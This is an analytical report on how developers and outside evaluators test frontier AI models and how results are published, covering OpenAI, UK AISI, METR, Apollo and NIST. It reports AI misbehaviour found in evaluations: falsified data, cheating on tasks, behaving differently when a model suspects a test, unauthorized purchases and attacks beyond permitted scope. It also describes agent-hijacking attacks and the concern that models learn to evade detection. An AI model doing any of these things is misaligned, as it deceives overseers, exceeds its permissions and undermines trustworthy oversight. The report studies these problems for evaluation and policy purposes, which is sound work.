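The choice of test conditions can also change how models compare. OpenAI tested its models in simulated office software, on tasks designed to provoke mistakes. Sol caused unintended harm, such as making an unauthorized purchase, in 18.8 percent of cases, and Astra did in 3.4 percent. When OpenAI added the instructions that tell agents when to ask for approval, which users get by default, the rates fell to 8.0 and 3.0 percent. Sol was about 5.5 times as likely as Astra to cause harm without the instructions, and about 2.7 times as likely with them. OpenAI published both sets of figures, but a company that wanted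 to exaggerate its progress could have published only the first.

Developers also decide when to retire a test. OpenAI dropped two older tests of agent hijacking because recent models nearly always passed them, and it warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. Both decisions are reasonable, but they make it hard for outsiders to track trends across system cards.

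People who build a product can overlook its weaknesses. In 2025, NIST's AI center found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on the customer's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the center's team first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with agent hijacking into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI's staff knew the product far better, but the attack required expertise in both conventional security and AI agents, which the center's team had.

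### What outsiders checked in the Astra card

The card covers jailbreaks, hijacking, health advice, factual errors, the protection of teenagers, and whether the model stays within its instructions, but outsiders checked only some of this.

Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested how easily Sol and Astra could be hijacked. In OpenAI's earlier test, which used an automated attacker, the share of attacks that succeeded had fallen from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, an eighteenfold improvement. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks of its own and allowed up to 15 tries per scenario. It estimated that at least one try would succeed in 27.0 percent of scenarios with Sol and 8.5 percent with Astra, only a threefold improvement.

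The number of tries doesn't explain the difference. If the tries are independent, Gray Swan's figures correspond to success rates of about 2.1 and 0.6 percent per try, still only a 3.5-fold improvement. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI had trained Astra using the same kind of automated attacker that it used in its test. Both tests show that Astra is harder to hijack, but Gray Swan's is probably the better guide to how much harder it is for attackers who use other methods.

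Apollo Research had three days to look for deception and sabotage. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In 41 percent of samples, or 51 percent at the highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore doesn't regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's character, and OpenAI included that caveat in the card.

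The sections on factual errors and teenagers contain only OpenAI's own tests. These tests use real or realistic ChatGPT conversations, which outsiders would struggle to get for privacy reasons alone.

OpenAI has kept correcting the card since the release. Six days later it added that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere. On 22 September it changed Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. OpenAI logs these changes publicly, which is good practice, although most people who read the card in launch week will never see them.

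### Results side by side

The table compares OpenAI's results with those from UK AISI, METR (2026) and the puzzle benchmark in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. METR's row has no OpenAI figure because the disagreement is within METR's own data.

| What was at issue | Model | Outside evaluator | OpenAI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving unfamiliar puzzle games | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness | 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features (also run by ARC Prize) | What the model remembers between moves |
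| Length of software task it can do | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | – | How METR scores cheating |
| Attacks outside the permitted scope | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% of runs | 55.4% of runs | Different tests |
| Attacks outside the permitted scope | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% of runs | 0% of runs | Different tests |
| Hacking ability | GPT-6 Astra | Broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run | Rated "Critical", its top level | Little, since they agree |

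ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and scores higher for using fewer moves. ARC Prize tests every company's model in the same standard harness. In it, the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write down after each move.

OpenAI objected to this in July 2026, when Sol scored 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long histories, as it does in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much.

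OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it was right that the standard harness handicapped its model. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. The standard one is useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, and the other shows what customers can expect if they use OpenAI's tools. If the benchmark measured a dangerous ability, the higher score would matter more, and an evaluator that used only its own harness could give false reassurance.

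News reports mixed up the two harnesses by comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. The like-for-like figure for Astra was 62.7 percent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison, which the site had made in its launch coverage.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person would need to complete it. METR estimates the horizon by fitting the item response formula that exam boards use to the model's successes and failures. The formula takes the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability and the logarithm of the task's length as the task's difficulty.

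METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In a hypothetical set of ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours, a model might solve three honestly, fail two and cheat on five. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30 percent, which suggests a horizon below 16 hours. Counting it as success gives 80 percent, which suggests a much longer horizon. Discarding the five runs gives 60 percent, but from only half the data.

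The three methods gave estimates of 11.3 hours, more than 270 hours, and 71 hours for Sol's real results. The 95 percent interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as failure is METR's usual rule and seems the most sensible, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task without cheating. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

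METR's own test of Sol had failed, but it still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that Sol's developer, OpenAI, had shared.

UK AISI checks for cheating by having people read the transcripts behind all its published capability results. As far as it knows, no model has cheated in them without being caught. That is reassuring, but reading transcripts is slow, and readers would miss any cheating that was hidden well enough.

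The results on unauthorized attacks are the hardest to reconcile because OpenAI and UK AISI rank the same two models in opposite order.

OpenAI gave the models hacking exercises that were extremely hard or impossible. It also planted a decoy, a nearby system that contained an answer but that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol attacked the decoy in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra never did. (In its launch announcement, OpenAI puts Sol's figure at 48 percent, perhaps because it averaged over other levels of effort.)

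UK AISI also used difficult hacking exercises, but in a simulation that appeared to have internet access and put no real system at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Both OpenAI and UK AISI ran their tests without the usual cyber safeguards, so safeguards can't explain the reversal.

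One likely reason is that the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI designed its decoy after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI's training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions. Astra may have learned to leave nearby test equipment alone without learning to respect boundaries in general. Skill could also matter, since a weaker model may attempt an attack and fail to complete it. But UK AISI found that Astra also engaged more in other kinds of unauthorized behaviour, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

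Astra may also have recognized that the internet in UK AISI's test was fake. It often considered this possibility and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because nobody would be harmed, the 29.2 percent figure overstates the danger. In OpenAI's test, the same suspicion could have made Astra behave well.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected the results. UK AISI's early results, which OpenAI included in the system card, showed unauthorized attacks in 60 of 499 runs. The number fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly. A real incident supports this. In an earlier UK AISI test with a live internet connection, Sol took two unauthorized actions, and OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents exactly how they could use the internet. Even with the clearer instructions, two violations in 500 runs is a lot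 for a model with millions of users.

(The early rate of 12 percent is also well below the 29.2 percent that UK AISI published later. UK AISI did follow-up experiments in between, so it may have changed the test.)

OpenAI deserves some credit for printing the early results. But the card's opening summary states that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope, and it doesn't mention UK AISI's findings, which appear much later in the card. The card gives no UK AISI figure for Sol. Readers couldn't learn until 28 September, 25 days after the launch, that an outside test ranked the models the other way, although UK AISI may not have had the comparison ready sooner.

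METR had anticipated a related difficulty in June. It found Sol's obvious misbehaviour reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR wrote that it might worry if a later model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Astra raises this concern because it received fewer flags than Sol, wrote less informative reasoning and, in several evaluations, more often mentioned being tested.

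OpenAI partly addressed this concern in its replay of staff tasks by setting aside every case in which either model mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. This evidence is limited because models don't always write down their suspicions.

OpenAI and outside evaluators agree on GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI rated it "Critical", meaning that, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the private evaluator Irregular, also found a sharp increase in ability. In December, UK AISI published the results of a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, while Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack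 AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The successor's typical attack took about 15 hours and cost $168.

UK AISI disclosed three problems with its test, which may therefore exaggerate what the models could do to a real company. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended, one of the usual Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and no human defenders were watching. Even so, the difference between Astra and Sol is hard to dismiss, and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate a rating that forced it to restrict its product.

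### When the developer corrects the outsiders

Besides ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI has found fault with another test that outsiders trusted. In February 2026 it published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had helped to clean up two years earlier. It examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. Of these, at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

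Those percentages amount to about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. A perfect programmer who had never seen the problems might therefore score as low as 84 percent. Yet Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored about 90 percent when NIST's AI center ran the benchmark in July. Skill alone could produce that score, because a faulty test may still accept some correct solutions, and NIST counts the share of test cases passed. But a model can also pass a faulty test by remembering the original fix, so a score that high no longer clearly reflects skill.

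OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, in place of SWE-bench Verified, but later found faults in Pro as well. NIST's center was still using Verified five months after the first audit, and its July report on GLM-5.2 doesn't discuss Verified's faults.

OpenAI may have had a reason to discredit this benchmark, since Anthropic's best models beat OpenAI's on the center's run of it. Readers can still use OpenAI's evidence without trusting its motives, because the benchmark problems are public and anyone willing to take the time can check whether a test rejects a correct solution. They can't check a score on private data this way.

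Developers are well placed to audit popular benchmarks because they run them constantly and see exactly where their models fail. But they have more reason to look for tests that are unfair to their models than for tests that are too easy on them, so outsiders still need to look for the latter.

### Harms that developers leave to outsiders

All these comparisons cover only what both sides chose to test. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Anka Reuel and colleagues (2025) compared how each side covers social harms such as bias, invasion of privacy, environmental damage and poor working conditions. They examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 post-release evaluations, and they interviewed developers. They did not study how capable the models were.

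One study found that developers' reporting on the harms of their AI systems was sparse and often superficial, and had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. It found that universities, nonprofits and other outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance between groups more broadly and rigorously.

Only the developer can reliably report where its training data came from, how much energy it used, or how it treated the people who labelled and moderated content. In the interviews, developers indicated that they often gave such disclosures low priority unless disclosure helped to sell the product or a regulation required it.

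This fits the Astra card, which has substantial sections on health, self-harm and teenagers. Failures in these areas harm OpenAI's own customers and could lead to lawsuits and bad press. People who never use the product but live near a data centre or moderate its training data have much less influence over what a developer tests.

The study shows what organizations reported, which may differ from what they tested. A developer could have measured bias carefully and not published the results, but those results would be of little use to readers outside the company.

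### What could explain a gap?

When an independent assessor's score is lower than the developer's, there are usually several more ordinary explanations to rule out before concluding that the developer cheated.

Results depend on the test harness, as ARC-AGI-3 shows, and on how long the model may reason and how many tokens it may use. UK AISI found that raising the compute limit in agent tests changes both models' measured ability and how fast the frontier seems to advance. NIST's center acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and suspects that its prompts, harness and token limits are the reason.

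These causes can be hard to separate. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of effort in both harnesses. In the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum. With OpenAI's memory features, it stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 percent. Changing the harness therefore raised the score by about 36 points at maximum effort but about 80 points at low effort, so how much of the gap is due to the harness depends on the effort level.

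The model may also have changed between the tests, as it had when Epoch AI got a much lower score for o3 than OpenAI had announced. Safeguards can change too. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before release, but UK AISI couldn't properly test the final version. Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word for the fix. In such a case, the outsider's bad result and the developer's good one may both be correct, but for different versions.

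Developers can report results selectively in two ways. A developer might repeat a test and publish only the best run, much as companies could try many private versions of a model before a public ranking. Or it might run many tests once each and publish only those on which the model did well. In the second case every published score is accurate, so an outsider who repeats the published tests will confirm them all. NIST's center reproduced two of GLM-5.2's scores in this way, but such a check can't reveal what a developer left out.

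A comparison that could tell these explanations apart might work like this:

1. The developer freezes one version of the model, and both teams use a digital fingerprint to confirm that they are testing it.
2. Before anyone runs anything, both teams publish the full list of tests, the number of tries and the scoring rules, including what counts as cheating. They commit to publishing every result.
3. Half the tasks come from the developer's usual tests, and half are new ones that the outsider has kept sealed.
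4. Each team runs the tasks in both harnesses, with safeguards on and off, and with a small and a large computing budget. That makes eight combinations per team.
5. People who don't know which team produced a transcript check a sample of the scores.

If the independent assessor's scores match the developer's once the harness and budget are the same, differences in set-up caused the original gap. If they match on the developer's tasks but fall on sealed tasks of similar difficulty, the developer has probably trained or tuned the model for its own tests. If the developer's published scores are higher than the new ones even under identical conditions, it may have picked its best runs.

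This last pattern is visible only across many tests. Suppose luck gives each score a standard error of 3 points, and the developer publishes the best of five runs on each test. The published scores will be about 3.5 points too high on average. A drop of 3.5 points in a new run of a single test could easily be chance. But an average drop that large over 40 tests is about six times its standard error, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

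To detect missing tests, an outsider also needs the developer's internal record of every test it ran, and the company could still withhold part of that record. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and place the best current practice at the lowest level.

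None of the gaps between OpenAI's results and the outsiders' proves selective reporting. Differences in set-up explain the gap in puzzle scores, the spread in METR's results comes from its own scoring rules, and the two tests of unauthorized attacks measured different situations. The clearest lapse is the emphasis in the opening summary of the Astra card. But these comparisons are possible largely because OpenAI let outsiders test its models and published some unfavorable results. A developer that gave nobody early access and published only a few benchmark scores would have far fewer visible gaps.

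## Who decides whether the results are published?

Readers could compare OpenAI's results with UK AISI's because both had published them. Even a well-designed test that is free of the developer's influence can do nothing for the public if outsiders aren't allowed to read the result. Officials can act on a secret result and the developer can use it to fix a fault, but a hospital can't use it to choose a model, and outsiders can't catch the tester's mistakes. NIST's AI center found one of its own mistakes only by reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted.

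Whoever controls publication can also mislead readers without altering any results. Suppose a tester examines 100 of 200 new models and finds a serious flaw in 20, and the untested models are flawed at the same rate. If someone blocks the 20 bad reports, the public sees 80 clean reports, all accurate, and 120 models without a report. A third of those 120 are flawed (20 that the tester caught and 20 that it never examined), so a missing report is only weak evidence of a flaw. But if the tester also publishes a list of the 100 models it examined, readers can see which 20 reports were withheld.

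### Executive Order 14409

The center lost two directors in 2026. In April, the White House asked the first, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only days in the job. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, then became acting director as well.

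President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration had pulled an earlier version a few weeks before, when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing. Trump said he didn't want the government to slow innovation. The signed version gives the government up to 30 days with a model, instead of the 90 officials had considered, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*.

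The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the procedure, which deals only with cyber capabilities:

1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark with a classified threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking service, sets the standard. The same person makes the final decision on which models meet it. Those models are "covered frontier models".
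3. The government asks the developer for access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer can then release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, before anyone else gets it.

A developer can refuse. The order rules out using its text to create a mandatory licence for AI models. But Mondaq warns that companies may feel they have little choice because refusing could damage their reputation and attract scrutiny from security agencies.

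The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both writes the standard and applies it, and wants outside assessors added to the process. It worries that nobody outside the process has the right expertise to catch errors. This worry is realistic, since outsiders have found many faults in public benchmarks. If the NSA's harness held back a model as badly as ARC Prize's standard harness held back GPT-5.6 Sol, the model could fall below the threshold, and only people with a security clearance could notice.

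### What exactly stopped?

In the week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal was the first to report a halt to the center's reports. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reprints the article in full. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the order. The center kept testing models and working with other agencies. White House officials had also made it take down its May announcement of new agreements with developers.

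So the reported instruction was narrower than a ban on publishing, and it was tied to a period of time. Later events are hard to square with a complete halt:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | Officials tell the center to stop publishing model assessments, the Journal reports |
| July | The center publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 23 July | The center and UK AISI publish their assessment of Kimi K3 |
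| August | Congress starts asking why the center's reports have stopped |
| October | Scale AI releases a chemistry benchmark it developed with the center |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that the center has stopped publishing its research |
| 24 November | The center publishes draft guidance on uplift studies |

The Associated Press account is too broad if "research" includes guidance on methods. The center seems to have stopped publishing new results on particular models, with two exceptions in July and none known since. The administration hasn't explained the exceptions. Both concerned Chinese open-weight models, which the AI Action Plan requires the center to assess in public, and a report on a model that anyone can download reveals few of its developer's secrets. The instruction may also have lapsed for a while, or officials may have approved the two reports individually.

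The June instruction can't explain the longer gap in reports on American models, which had already lasted almost 18 months.

The Journal's account also suggests that the halt was partly a dispute over authority. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve the center's powers and give it more resources. A developer may have good reasons to want a competent tester, but it also has an interest in dealing with civilian staff it already knows instead of security agencies that might delay a launch. Analysts told the Journal that the security agencies would be unlikely to share findings as the center had.

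### The framework that companies can read

The order also called for a voluntary framework setting out how the reviews would work. On 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was complete but wouldn't say what was in it or who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). White House staff went through it with AI companies the next day. The White House had no plans to publish it, and only companies in the process would get the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

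In September, when the framework was still confidential, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* pointed out that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say whether one took place. The public knows that the government reviewed GPT-6 Astra because Sam Altman chose to say that OpenAI had submitted the model and found the process "productive". The reviewers' findings are not public.

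Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people demand federal records, and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) accuses the executive branch of deciding "which models may be released, when, and to whom", almost entirely in secret. The alleged power goes beyond the order, which lets developers decline to take part. But the Commerce Department had already used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, so companies have reason to doubt how voluntary participation is.

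The White House science office responded within weeks with 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussion. On 30 October the government refused to release anything else. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

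The refusal came with an index of the withheld records, and the index is more informative than the 132 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes it:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, is the record the government offers on its legal authority.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have a covered model before its release. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

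If the dates are right, officials were approving partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. They may have used an earlier version, but nobody outside the government can check what rules they applied to those first decisions.

The government claims several grounds for withholding, including national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of advice to the president. There is a good case for withholding some of the material, such as the partner lists, which come from developers' confidential customer lists. It is harder to believe that no sentence of a seven-page framework is safe to release, especially as a White House spokesperson had earlier argued that the government needn't share even unclassified material with the public, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Sam Hammond of the Foundation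 for American Innovation, who also filed a request, argues that the cyber director's office and the agencies cannot claim executive privilege. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of this by early November.

### How much needs to be secret?

Some secrecy makes a cyber test better. If the government published its hacking tasks, developers could train on them and criminals could learn from them. A foreign intelligence service might also learn from a detailed report which model to steal and what to use it for. Semafor's *View*, a commentary, adds that the government may mainly want a head start on new capabilities for attack and defence, which any country would keep to itself. It concedes that nobody approves medicines or cars on the basis of secret tests, and that secrecy does little to build confidence in the government's ability to evaluate models.

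These arguments support secrecy about the test's contents much better than secrecy about the program's rules. In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, sees good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* similarly objects to hiding the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. It also argues that secrecy harms the government itself. People will suspect favouritism when officials approve a model and a grudge when they block one, and nobody can disprove either suspicion without seeing the reasoning.

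A precise definition of covered models carries a risk, because a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold. But the developers best placed to do this are in the program and have already seen the framework.

Secret rules also favour the companies that have already seen them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House mostly left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. A small company can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know what would trigger one, while OpenAI and Anthropic can plan their launches around the rules.

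Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. A report on whether a model leaks medical records or discriminates against job applicants would be of very little use to an enemy, so the reasons for keeping findings about hacking secret don't apply to it.

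### Closer to the White House

The center's staff may also be moving. On 12 October CNA relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. These accounts may describe different stages of one plan, and neither establishes that anyone has moved.

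A White House official gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason for the move. That may be fair, since the center's test results reportedly had little influence on the department's decision to block Anthropic's models, and testers are harder to ignore when they work near the decision-makers. Supporters also told the Associated Press that the move could bring the center prominence and perhaps money, which it badly needs.

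Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings to suit its politics or the AI industry. They haven't produced an example of an altered finding, but Cairncross, who would supervise the three officials, is reportedly among those who told the center to stop publishing. The center could work closely with the White House and still publish openly if, for instance, it briefed the White House first and could publish a month later without anyone's permission. None of the reported plans includes such a protection.

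### How Britain publishes

UK AISI is also part of the government, inside the science ministry, yet it regularly publishes results on named American models, including unfavorable ones. In September 2026, when OpenAI was presenting GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its permitted scope, UK AISI published a test in which Astra did worse. In December it reported three faults in its own simulated network along with the results. Readers need that kind of detail to judge how much a score is worth, even though reporting it could make the tester look bad.

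The institute has also used more cautious formats. When it published its first results in May 2024, it gave the five models colour names, so readers could see what the models could do without knowing who made them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models and mostly described how abilities were changing. Anonymous results are useless to someone choosing between two products, but legislators can use them to see whether a danger is growing, and they give a nervous developer less reason to refuse access.

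The British institute depends on developers' cooperation, and no law obliges it to publish, so a future minister could presumably stop it from publishing. Freedom to publish also doesn't help when the institute can't run a proper test, as happened with the final version of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

Money explains part of the difference between the two countries, since a well-staffed institute can write more reports, but it can't explain the June halt, because the center had already done the tests.

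### Limits on private evaluators and universities

Evaluators outside government usually sign a confidentiality agreement to get early access to a model, and its terms determine how much control the company has over what is published. If the company may only comment on a draft, it can point out errors, but the evaluator can ignore its comments. If it may remove trade secrets, it can delete a description of its filters, and perhaps stretch the definition of a secret to delete more. If it has to approve the whole report, it can stop the findings from being published.

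METR accepted an approval clause at least once, for its August 2025 report on GPT-5. It disclosed in the report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, which it said was true of no other report on its website. Such a clause weakens a report even if the company changes nothing, because readers can't tell what the evaluator left out to get approval. METR did tell readers about the condition, whereas Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI over FrontierMath stopped it for a time from even revealing the partnership.

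The terms of the embedded evaluations of autumn 2026 vary. Anthropic can veto what its lowest-tier evaluators publish, while Apollo Research has the right to describe the access OpenAI gave it. The disputes that followed were mostly about access and the quality of the analysis, and no evaluator has publicly accused a company of removing a finding. Ryan Greenblatt publicly criticized the AI-generated analysis in his own team's Hugging Face investigation, which made the team's work look worse but helps readers judge its conclusions.

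A company can influence what evaluators publish without censoring them or asking for changes. The Associated Press points out that developers can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. An evaluator who hopes to be invited to test the next model therefore has a reason to describe a serious failure as an "area for improvement".

The White House accord of September 2026 will add more outside checks. On 3 December the administration met six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have independent committees of their boards review compliance by the end of January 2027. The reported terms don't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings. If the companies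 keep the findings private, the auditors may still make the models safer, but the public will have no more evidence than before.

University researchers who use ordinary customer accounts generally don't need a developer's approval to publish. They lose some of that freedom when they accept early access or secret data. American export rules already contain a workable compromise. They largely exempt university research when the researchers are free to publish, even if a sponsor checks the draft for its own confidential information. The exemption is lost if the sponsor can block the results for other reasons. Many universities refuse sponsors a veto anyway and allow only a short delay for review. A university that wants to test unreleased models could insist on the same terms.

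### A public summary and a classified annex

Governments often split a sensitive report in two. Anyone can read the summary, while people with a clearance can read the annex. For a cyber evaluation, the split could look like this:

| Part of the evaluation | Danger in publishing it | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and working attacks | Developers could train on them, and criminals could use them | Keep in the annex |
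| A new flaw in a real product | Attackers could use it until someone fixes it | Publish after a fixed delay |
| Names of trusted partners | They could reveal a developer's customers | Publish the criteria, and names with consent |
| Overall score | It could advertise the best model for hacking | Publish in broad bands |
| Model version, dates, type of access and hours of work | Very little | Publish in full |

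Security researchers have long used fixed delays, commonly giving a company 90 days to repair a flaw before describing it publicly, whether or not the repair is finished. Without a deadline, a company could postpone the report indefinitely. Similarly, after NIST's AI center found flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI fixed them and then described them publicly. But OpenAI chose to do so, and another developer could have kept quiet.

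If the center needs approval to publish, a busy or reluctant official can stop a report by doing nothing. If the report instead comes out after 60 days unless a named official objects in writing, that official has to take responsibility for the delay, and Congress can ask them to explain it.

The summary of a classified annex may not match the annex itself. The office that wrote both could truthfully report that a model "did not exceed the threshold" when it fell short by one task out of fifty, or when the testers ran out of time. Someone outside that office who has access to both documents therefore has to compare them. This could be an agency's inspector general, the staff of a congressional committee, or a cleared expert from a university. The reviewer would only have to certify that the summary is a fair account of the annex, or object publicly that it isn't, and could do either without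 revealing anything from the annex.

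## Should NIST test models itself, or license others to do it?

NIST could help the public judge frontier models by testing them itself, as its AI center does now, or by writing methods for others to use, as in its draft guidance on benchmarks. It could also accredit private laboratories, checking that they are competent and leaving the testing to them. Most of the new laws and bills rely on outside assessors, so someone has to decide which assessors are good enough. NIST has done this for assessors of cryptographic products for three decades.

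### How NIST certifies cryptography

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data and handles secret keys. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information have to use modules that have passed the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST and the Canadian government set up in 1995. A company gets a certificate roughly like this:

1. NIST publishes a standard, currently FIPS 140-3, and the checks that show whether a module meets each requirement.
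2. NIST's laboratory accreditation program examines the staff, equipment and procedures of private laboratories, and comes back periodically to check them again.
3. The company chooses an accredited laboratory and pays it.
4. The laboratory tests the module and writes a report. To test an algorithm, it gives the module inputs from NIST and compares the outputs with the correct answers.
5. Government reviewers read the report, ask questions and issue a certificate, which normally lasts five years.

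The company picks and pays its own tester, an arrangement that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat. It does less damage here because the requirements are precise, the government reads every report, and a laboratory that loses its accreditation can no longer do this work. In the program's early years, NIST reported that testing found security flaws in about half of the modules, and the companies fixed them before getting a certificate.

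But reading every report takes time. In the early 2020s, modules commonly waited more than a year for a government reviewer after the laboratory finished testing them. In 2024 the program began issuing two-year interim certificates to reduce the backlog.

A small shortage of reviewers is enough to cause a long queue. Suppose a program receives 25 reports a month and can review 20. After two years it has a backlog of 120 reports, and a new report waits six months for review. A frontier model could be out of date by then. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by December UK AISI had published a test of its successor.

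Certificates also apply to an exact version of a module. When a company repairs a flaw, an agency may have to choose between the certified version with the flaw and the repaired version without a certificate. AI developers change their models and filters far more often than companies change these modules, so the problem would arise constantly.

A certificate is also only as good as the standard behind it. In 2013 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, discovered that one random number generator in their certified module couldn't work at all in normal use, although it had passed the required tests. The bigger problem was the generator's algorithm, Dual_EC_DRBG, which had been in NIST's standards since 2006. Many cryptographers came to believe that the NSA had designed it with a backdoor, and NIST dropped it in 2014. Better laboratories couldn't have kept the algorithm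 out of certified products, because their job was to check products against the standard.

Outside researchers were able to point out the possible backdoor in 2007 because NIST had published the algorithm. Nobody outside the government can check the NSA's classified benchmark for AI models in the same way.

### Accrediting without a stable standard

Encrypting a given message with a given key and method has one right answer, and it will be the same in ten years. The previous version of the cryptographic standard lasted about two decades. Frontier AI testing has no comparably stable answers or standards. NIST's guidance on benchmarks and on uplift studies is still in draft, and its center was using a popular coding benchmark months after OpenAI had found serious faults in it.

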